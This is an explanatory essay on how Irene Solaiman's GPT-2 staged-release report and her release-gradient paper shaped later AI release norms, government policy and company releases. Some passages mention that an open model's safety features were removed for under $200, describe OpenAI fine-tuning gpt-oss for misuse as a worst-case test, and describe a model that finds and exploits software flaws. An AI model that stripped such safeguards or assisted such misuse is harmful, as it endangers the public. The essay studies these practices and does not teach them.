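# How Irene Solaiman's work on staged release and the release gradient influenced later AI release norms

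## Staged release in 2019 and the release gradient in 2023

Irene Solaiman is an American AI policy researcher. She was first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing the language model GPT-2 in stages. In 2023, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, she was sole author of a paper that arranged ways of releasing AI systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open. She has been Hugging Face's Chief Policy Officer since 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Irene Solaiman*.

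Both works concern whether a developer should keep a finished AI model in-house, let people use it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to copy. Similar ideas now appear in guidance from research bodies, in government documents and in companies' release plans, but it is not obvious how much Solaiman influenced them. A document that cites her is direct evidence of influence. Shared vocabulary without a citation is weaker evidence, and a company may have adopted a practice that resembles her proposal for unrelated reasons.

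A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and can write whole passages by doing this repeatedly. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. The learned values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as product reviews or political manifestos. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. A developer who wants to keep the weights private can instead let people use the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the developer's servers.

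Before 2019, AI researchers usually published everything. They expected one another to upload the code and parameter values behind a paper so that others could check the work and build on it, as Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it did so because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the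 decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

OpenAI introduced the name "staged release" in a May update to the same post. It described the practice as the gradual release of a family of models, so that people could assess the models' properties, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release before the next one. Solaiman is not among the eight people who signed that update or the seven who wrote the February post. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) followed in August, with a fuller version in November. It lists fifteen authors in descending order of contribution, with Solaiman first. Later writers cite this report for staged release, but OpenAI had begun the practice before the report was published.

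| Date in 2019 | Size of model released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template legal agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and those figures still turn up in accounts from the time.)

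Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably, so the smaller ones were safer to check for problems first. Staged release relied on this difference. OpenAI would release one size, watch how people used it, run tests, and use the results to decide about the next size. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped the nine months would give other researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become warier of what it reads.

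For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others were likely to publish something equivalent, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses. It set no thresholds for these factors. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might still change its plan to release the largest model, but nothing did. By November, other groups had published larger language models, which removed much of the reason for withholding OpenAI's largest, but OpenAI finished the sequence anyway to give the field a complete "test case".

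### What the research between stages found

Four institutions studied the models while OpenAI was still withholding the larger ones. Cornell University looked at whether people believe machine-written news. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the output of fine-tuned versions, and the University of Oregon developed bias probes, prompts designed to reveal a model's biases.

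Partners got the unreleased model itself under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface to it, or both. A partner could use the model only for approved internal research, could not pass it on, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI, whose model the partners were evaluating, could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

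Cornell's research was the most directly relevant to the final stage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch surveyed 200 people for each of the three larger models. Each respondent read a story that GPT-2 had generated from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, then rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The mean was 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the one with 1.5 billion. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest model.

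One weakness of that inference is that the benchmark was a model OpenAI had itself published in August, and both larger models scored significantly higher than the 355-million-parameter version. If a developer compares each size only with the one before it, small enough steps will always look acceptable. All the stories also began with the same sentence, so the survey covers only a small part of what people might do with the model.

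OpenAI found that text from the largest GPT-2 model was harder to detect than text from the smallest. A simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers limited GPT-2 to its 40 most likely choices for each next word, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. OpenAI also built a stronger detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, which reached about 95% accuracy on the largest model. But OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% or better, since it must raise very few false alarms. It concluded that detectors needed to be combined with human judgment and metadata, such as the timing of posts and the links between accounts.

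Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writing, and the text it generated mostly matched the ideology of the source material. On a small sample, an existing detector performed far worse on this text than on ordinary GPT-2 output.

Taken alone, those findings count against release. Solaiman and colleagues weighed them against the beneficial uses they had seen, such as writing aids and code completion, and the lack of visible misuse. They divided possible misusers into people with little skill, people able to build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers, and monitored online forums for signs of the first two. They saw some talk of misuse, which had died down by mid-May, and no sign of anyone writing code for it. This is decent evidence about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that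 it reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public.

OpenAI's own bias tests were more exploratory. The team read at least 100 outputs for each prompt and found that "criminal" tended to produce male pronouns and "God" Christian text. A Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day produced mostly English or gibberish. Apart from some improvement in handling other languages, the team found no significant difference in bias between the two largest models, so the results were little help in choosing between them.

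### The report's recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations about publication norms, the shared expectations about what AI researchers publish, when, and after what review. One was to build frameworks for navigating tradeoffs. They had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and saw an urgent need for a principled way to do so.

They also wanted infrastructure for distributed risk analysis, so that many outside groups could examine a model before its release. Negotiating each agreement from scratch had taken a lot of work, so they suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, much as some genomics projects share data. They recognized that every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely.

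The remaining recommendation was for communication channels between organisations. The effect of withholding a model depends on whether others are about to publish a similar one, which OpenAI had not known before February. By the time of the recommendation, the company was contributing to a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other organisations.

### The dispute over GPT-2

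Many machine-learning researchers disliked the February announcement. They saw it as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy largely appreciated it, according to a later account by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reported accusations of fear-mongering and suggestions that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

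Hugh Zhang made a longer argument in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang wrote that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang thought this was why Photoshop did so little damage. Zhang also argued that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse, and pointed to mistakes in OpenAI's showcase sample, where unicorns with a single "distinctive horn" have four horns a sentence later.

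The survey evidence weakens that last point. Many of Cornell's respondents noticed that the stories were illogical, and some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought the author was not human. The Gradient's opposing essay, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also doubted the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The two camps were closer than the titles suggest. Zhang allowed that a short delay might be advisable for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI committed to a date.

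Zhang also complained that secrecy obstructs research, because nobody can verify or extend a model they cannot obtain. Critics cited by VentureBeat worried especially about scientists without the resources to replicate the model. OpenAI responded by sharing the larger models with partners and publishing a dataset of the models' outputs. Solaiman and colleagues conceded part of the point, writing that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources. Crootof also worried that a developer might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and proposed that developers publish their reasons so that others can judge them, which OpenAI had largely done.

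Replication posed a harder problem for staged release. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built their own 1.5 billion parameter version. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and released the weights. They argued that delaying release works only if a model is hard to reproduce, and that public models help people build detectors. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had replicated GPT-2 earlier and announced that he would publish his model, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

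OpenAI's February post acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, and argued only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. In the final report, Solaiman and colleagues went further and admitted that "motivated actors can still replicate results" without any release. They expected staged release to affect mainly people of low and moderate skill. The remaining argument was that staged release gained time, but it gained less than the nine months in the schedule, because the Brown weights were public after about six.

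The episode does support the recommendation on communication. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach OpenAI with technical questions but failed, while OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups had progressed in replicating GPT-2.

Some developers followed OpenAI's example within months. Crootof reported that the builders of GROVER, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, held back its largest version partly because of OpenAI's argument. They made that choice in May, before any version of the report existed, so it is evidence for the influence of OpenAI's decision rather than Solaiman's text.

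### The gradient of 2023

By 2023 developers had many more release options than publishing weights sooner or later. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) surveyed systems for generating text, images or other media that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. She sorted them into six levels by how developers first released them.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Examples |
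|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Gain access in steps, with risk research in between | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | Enter prompts and see outputs through the developer's interface | Midjourney, ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 |
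| Downloadable | Copy and alter the model, but without components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Copy the model and all its other components | GPT-J, GPT-Neo, BLOOM |

Staged release fits this scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five levels describe what people can do at a given moment. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today, and it is listed as staged only because of how OpenAI first released it.

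Downloadable and fully open models are both open-weight, but they are separate levels because a system includes more than its weights. Solaiman distinguishes the model itself from the components that help outsiders analyse its risks, such as training data and evaluation results, and from those that help them rebuild it, such as training code and settings.

Gating means giving access only to users whom the developer has approved. It is a separate choice from the level of access, which determines what users can do with the system. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or a download, or open any of them to everyone. Only a fully open system cannot be gated, by definition. How well gating works depends on the level. A developer can revoke access to a model on its own servers, but approved users who have downloaded the weights can send them to someone else, so Solaiman calls gated downloads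 unreliable, though still a barrier. She regards API access as well suited to structured access, in which people can study a model within limits that the developer sets and monitors, without receiving the weights.

More open releases on the gradient allow more outside scrutiny but give the developer less control. The developer of a closed system can track users, limit how much they generate, and enforce content filters that someone with the weights could remove. But that developer alone decides who may examine the system and what counts as harmful output, and Solaiman worried about a few rich, mostly Western companies holding that power over systems used worldwide. Openness lets more people audit a system and help shape it, but makes misuse harder to trace or stop. It also does not spread power evenly, since many people who can download a large model lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman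 did not recommend a single level of openness. She argued for combining safeguards such as documentation, filters, usage policies and licences, and noted that no standards body existed to define a responsible release.

Her timelines show developers releasing systems fairly openly until GPT-2 and more restrictively afterwards. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while powerful models from large companies tended to be more closed. After 2021 the number of systems rose sharply, and so did the number that developers kept closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems. OpenAI restricted access without closing it off entirely more often than any other company, and the most open releases came from groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI and BigScience.

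The data do not prove that GPT-2's staged release led the industry to release models less openly. Solaiman says the set of systems is not exhaustive, and the order of events does not establish a cause. She suggests that larger models may need more safeguards, and also points to the number of large companies that could by then build such models and keep them closed.

The paper gives little guidance on how long to wait between stages, the most direct practical question that staged release raises. Solaiman writes that there is no standard time frame and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer may not have that long. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began.

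## How Partnership on AI and the US government used the two ideas

### Publication norms, 2019 to 2021

Partnership on AI began discussing how to delay risky releases before OpenAI coined the term "staged release". In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the two organisations hosted a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough, such as a system that generates video or one that finds security flaws in software. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) concluded that a single organisation probably could not keep a result from the public for good, because other laboratories might make similar progress and publish. They thought it more useful to ask what defences people could build during a delay.

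That is close to the reasoning behind staged release, but their account is about postponing publication rather than releasing a model in steps. The guests also disagreed on policy. In an informal survey of 20 researchers, Leibowicz and colleagues found sizeable groups in favour of each of three approaches: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. The researchers did agree that if the field restricted publication, it should have common rules rather than separate ones for each organisation.

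Crootof, writing in Lawfare, cited the event as an example of how OpenAI had "already influenced others". That influence came from the February decision, since the first version of the 2019 report would not appear for another five months.

The link to the report was more direct by November, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was working with the Partnership on AI on approaches "such as staged release and internal review processes", and that some member organisations were already trying out processes based on the project. They mentioned Salesforce's decision to publish its language model CTRL, and a steering committee that helped Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft design a competition for detecting deepfakes, but did not describe either as a staged release.

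Partnership on AI's web page for the project lists staged release as one of five ways to time a publication. It defines staged release much as OpenAI had practised it, as releasing less sophisticated versions first and observing the effect. The other four are waiting until safeguards are ready, waiting for an event such as a rival's approaching publication, announcing a release date in advance, and announcing a date for reconsidering. OpenAI had combined several of the five with GPT-2.

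The same page recommends viewing openness "as a spectrum" and treats the paper, data, model, code and API as things a researcher can release separately. Its text appears to date from about 2020 and 2021, well before Solaiman's gradient. The partnership could have been drawing on its own earlier work when it later wrote about degrees of openness.

The project's main product was a white paper, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It describes the staged release of GPT-2 as a recent pilot in responsible publication, alongside a rule at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that authors must discuss the broader impact of their work. It cites OpenAI's February 2019 post for GPT-2, but does not cite the 2019 report or name Solaiman. Two of her co-authors on that report, Miles Brundage and Jasmine Wang, gave feedback on the white paper, so its writers had access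 to the thinking behind the report.

Most of the six recommendations are meant to get researchers and their managers to consider harmful consequences earlier and discuss them openly. The last is for conferences and journals to set up a separate review for papers that pose a significant risk, and it is the only one that mentions staged release. The reviewers might suggest redacting part of a paper, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. OpenAI had chosen to stage the release of its own model, whereas here a publisher might ask an author to do so. Partnership on AI wanted publishers to use such measures only in "rare cases", because it thought the responsible course for most research was to publish as widely as possible.

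The white paper also recommends that authors report how much computing power they used, partly because this helps others estimate what a malicious group would need to train a similar model. Replication had been the main practical problem with withholding GPT-2, and this norm would at least make replication easier to predict.

### Guidance for deploying models, 2023 and 2024

The white paper left the deployment of AI products largely for later work. Partnership on AI took up that subject in October 2023 with *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers choose a model type and a release type on a website and get a list of recommended practices.

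There are three model types. Specialised models do one narrow task, such as generating music. The middle type covers general-purpose chatbots as well as narrower models that could cause serious harm, such as those that imitate voices. Frontier models significantly exceed the current state of the art. The four release types overlap considerably with Solaiman's six levels.

| Level on Solaiman's gradient | Closest release type in the 2023 guidance |
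|---|---|
| Fully closed | Closed development |
| Gradual or staged | None |
| Hosted; cloud-based or API | Restricted API and hosted access |
| Downloadable; fully open | Open access |
| No equivalent | Research release, for demonstrating concepts and sharing knowledge |

Under the guidance, a developer planning a staged release selects the release type that fits its current stage, then returns to the website as the plan progresses. Staging is not itself a release type, which avoids the awkwardness of treating it as a level of access. The guidance also drops the distinction between publishing only a model's weights and publishing its training data too, because it counts both as open access.

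Staged release has a bigger role in Partnership on AI's guidance than in the white paper. In its summary of the guidance, the partnership recommended staged releases and restricted access for all frontier models until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. It also warned against equating a model's size with its risk, so the stages no longer follow size as they did with GPT-2. The summary does not mention Solaiman. The resemblance to her gradient is weak evidence that the partnership borrowed from her, because it had been working on staged release with OpenAI since 2019 and had its own account of openness as a spectrum.

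A later report explicitly redefined the stages. In April 2024 the partnership and GitHub, a site for sharing code, held a workshop on open-weight models. The partnership published the results in July as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang. The "value chain" is everyone involved in getting a model to its users, including the companies that host it, adapt it and build applications on it. The report lists staged release as one of 15 strategies for reducing risk and makes the model's developer responsible for it. The developer would give the model first to a few trusted partners, then to a wider group of researchers and developers, and eventually to the public. It could begin by offering the model through an API, watch for new harms, and publish the weights later.

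With GPT-2, the public got a small model immediately and larger ones later. In this version, the model can stay the same while the group of people using it grows. This is a better test of the model the developer intends to publish, since nobody has to infer a large model's risks from a smaller one. But use through an API cannot reveal everything people will do with the weights, and Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that a model might leak during a restricted stage. They also noted continuing debate about which models should go through staged release.

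The US government report suggested that developers could release other components "in place of" the weights, such as the architecture and training data, so that researchers could check a model for bias. This does not fit easily on Solaiman's gradient, which has no level for publishing the other components without the weights. The report does not mention Solaiman in its text, acknowledgements or endnotes. Its page on staged release links instead to comments that Mozilla, GitHub and the University of California, Berkeley had sent to the government a few months earlier.

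### The gradient in the US government's request for comment

Those comments answered a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had told the department to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. By the order's definition, dual-use foundation models have at least tens of billions of parameters, far more than GPT-2 had, and perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

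NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The document cites *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* twice, which is direct evidence that Solaiman's work reached the agency. Footnote 2 cites the paper for the claim that large, publicly available models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral had fostered an ecosystem of "increasingly 'open'" advanced AI.

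The paper supports that claim poorly. Solaiman's survey found a trend towards more restrictive releases, and it covered releases only through the end of 2022, before Mistral released its first model in September 2023. Footnote 20 cites the paper more accurately, for the statement that there are "gradients" of openness from fully closed to fully open.

Several of NTIA's questions fit a graded view of access. The agency asked whether web applications, APIs and models running on local machines differ in their risks and benefits, and whether some other form of access might balance those risks and benefits better. It also asked how widely a developer must distribute weights before they count as "widely available", and suggested 10,000 or a million recipients as possible thresholds. Another question was whether particular people should or should not have access to open-weight models.

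NTIA also cited other reports that discuss the gradient. Footnote 2 cites *How Does Access Impact Risk? Assessing AI Foundation Model Risk Along a Gradient of Access*, a December 2023 report by Zoe Brammer of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. NTIA cited Brammer again, without citing Solaiman, for the argument that available weights and cheaper fine-tuning create opportunities for malicious actors, and that a lack of monitoring may worsen problems such as disinformation. It also cited *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, for the benefits of sharing models with groups that have fewer resources. That report includes a box on the gradient.

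### What the NTIA report took from Solaiman

NTIA received 332 comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In a section on the "spectrum" of openness, the report explains that developers can release weights, code, data and documentation separately and with different restrictions. The section's endnote quotes eight commenters, five of whom use the word "gradient", and cites Solaiman's paper and a similar discussion by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University.

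The popularity of the word is not strong evidence that Solaiman influenced the commenters. The request they were answering used the term "gradients", so some may have repeated it from there. Google, Intel and the Open Technology Institute gave references for their statements, but NTIA left out the references when it quoted them.

The same section describes staged release as a gradual release of "information and components", with time for safety research in between. NTIA quotes Solaiman's sentence about such research taking weeks, months or sometimes years, citing the 2023 paper. The sentence is odd guidance on timing, because Solaiman was explaining why there is no standard time frame. But the citation shows that NTIA used the paper for staged release as well as for the gradient.

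The chapter on policy returns to staged release, this time as a measure the government might impose, with developers giving progressively more people access as they evaluate the effects. NTIA listed it among possible restrictions on model weights, together with export controls, licensing requirements and outright bans on distribution. OpenAI had adopted staged release voluntarily, whereas the case for requiring it depended on whether the government should restrict open weights at all.

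### Marginal risk

To answer that question, the agency used marginal risk analysis. NTIA's *Background* chapter defines marginal risks as those that widely available weights add beyond the risks of closed models and other technologies. If a criminal could get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot, the open-weight model poses no marginal risk, however harmful that help may be. The same comparison applies to marginal benefits.

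A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is greater when a dual-use model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models and for technologies other than AI.
3. It comes from models whose developers have yet to release the weights, over and above the risk from open-weight models already in circulation.

The second condition excludes some serious harms. People already make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using open-weight models well below the size in the executive order, so restricting only the larger models would do little to stop them. The third condition is there because nobody can recall weights after publication. A government can only affect future releases, so it needs to know what those would add.

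But comparing each new model with those already available can miss how small increases in risk add up, a weakness the GPT-2 survey shared. NTIA partly anticipated this problem, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, but it did not explain how to measure accumulating risk.

The method also makes most of the gradient irrelevant because it divides models by whether their weights are widely available. Hosted and API access therefore both count as closed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which NTIA cites for its framework for assessing marginal risk, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues also reduced the gradient to whether a model's weights are public.

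That line is reasonable because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. According to a study cited by NTIA, removing the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, cost less than $200. Moving from one kind of hosted access to another has no comparable consequences. But the simplification omits intermediate choices, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, which NTIA had described in its own account of openness.

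### What the agency recommended

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter considers restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and might stop rival countries from building on American models. But restrictions might also obstruct safety research, drive investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

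NTIA found that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights by gathering evidence and comparing it with thresholds agreed in advance, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

An appendix shows how this could work for the risk that someone uses AI to build a weapon. Officials would track how much expertise a person still needs and how easily they can buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. The numbers and categories are only illustrative, but OpenAI had set no thresholds for releasing GPT-2.

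NTIA also wanted the government to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open-weight one. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Stability AI argued that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to eight to ten months. It got the older figure by treating GPT-2 as a closed model, although OpenAI had published all of its weights within nine months.

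The runway resembles staged release across a whole industry. The government would use closed models to anticipate problems with open ones, much as OpenAI had used smaller GPT-2 models to anticipate problems with the larger ones. This is only a resemblance, and the runway does not depend on a developer agreeing to release its own model in stages.

Solaiman's ideas had little visible effect on NTIA's main recommendation. The executive order had already set widely available weights as the subject, and NTIA based its argument on marginal risk and the shortage of evidence. Without the citations to Solaiman, the section on openness would have had weaker sourcing, but the case for monitoring would have been the same. NTIA recognized that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the models. Staged release might have helped, because a trial with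 limited access could produce some of that evidence earlier. NTIA recommended testing some models before their developers publish the weights, but it did not recommend a mandatory sequence of stages.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, six months after the report appeared. The agency had written its recommendations under that order, but they had never been binding and the revocation did not repeal them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for the federal government to encourage open-weight models, which is closer to promoting openness, an option the agency had considered but not chosen.

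## Staged and restricted releases by AI companies since GPT-2

In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, would become a foundation of responsible publication in AI. Developers have since restricted many powerful models, but usually by limiting who can use them rather than by releasing small versions first.

### From model size to access

GROVER's release came closest to copying the GPT-2 method. Its builders held back the largest version in May 2019. They had designed GROVER to write whole news articles, including the publication date and authors' names, so that they could study machine-written disinformation before it became common. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reported that the best existing detectors could tell GROVER's articles from real ones with only 73% accuracy, even with 5,000 of its articles to learn from. It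 also reported that the best models for generating fake news were the best at detecting it. This is a drawback of withholding, because a developer who keeps back the strongest generator also keeps back the strongest detector.

OpenAI changed its release method with its next language model, GPT-3, in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered the model through an API, which at first only let users send prompts and receive text. Until November 2021, people had to join a waiting list. OpenAI said it chose an API because selling access would help pay for its research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and misuse would be easier to stop.

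Offering GPT-3 through an API let OpenAI watch people use the full model from the start, but there was no final stage at which the public would get the weights. Solaiman notes that outsiders could still work out the sizes of the models behind the API with an evaluation tool from EleutherAI.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper cites the 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues for its way of sorting possible misusers by skill and resources, not for staged release. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's 2023 document on that model's risks and testing, also cites the report, as one of several references for the general statement that language models could affect society in many ways. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing it, with help from over 50 outside experts, before releasing it in March 2023. The two citations are direct evidence that OpenAI still used the report,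 but neither shows that the report determined how OpenAI released the models.

Some companies have widened access to their models in steps since GPT-2, but releasing models in increasing sizes never caught on. The news site The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues more broadly that gradual release never caught on, and that companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then shipped them. OpenAI, however, opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to invited users in April 2022, dropped the waiting list in September after strengthening its filters against sexual and violent images, and added an API in November. Solaiman used DALL·E 2 as an example when she drew up the gradient, so its release cannot be a result of her 2023 paper.

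### Two leaks

Staged release works only while the developer controls the weights. Stability AI planned to host Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. Since the company meant to publish them anyway, it mainly lost time for research and preparation.

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan. Solaiman had warned in her gradient paper weeks earlier that gated downloads are unreliable.

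A leak permanently ends a staged release because the developer can no longer restrict access to the model in response to what it learns. If research shows that a hosted model helps criminals, the developer can close their accounts, add a filter for everyone or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects leaked copies, and deleting most of the copies does not help much, since anyone who still has one can share it again. Further research may still help people defend themselves or inform the release of the next model.

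### Testing the worst case with gpt-oss

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes on the same day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had postponed the release from June to later in the summer, then delayed it again in July for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

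Before publishing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version for misuse in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become. For biology, the company trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, the company trained it to solve hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and did not substantially advance what people could already do.

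These tests served part of the purpose of staged release. OpenAI had watched for misuse of the smaller versions of GPT-2, while with gpt-oss it attempted the misuse itself. This approach exposes nobody to harm and accounts for the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. But OpenAI could only try the attacks it thought of, using 2025 methods, and people can keep inventing new ones for as long as the weights circulate. The comparison with other open-weight models also has the same baseline problem as the GPT-2 survey.

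### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The most prominent restricted release since GPT-2 came from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic said it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before models with similar abilities became common, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

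Anthropic would not widen access until it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these on a less capable Opus model first. This partly resembles the release of GPT-2, in which OpenAI used smaller models to prepare for a larger one, although Anthropic was testing the safeguards more than the model.

Outsiders could check some of the company's claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

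Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after Glasswing began, but they were also spending far more on looking, and earlier models were already good at finding them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. The model's clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Epoch AI still concluded that the danger was more than hype, because wide access to such a model would force people to patch software much faster.

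The restriction on the general public lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, but they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

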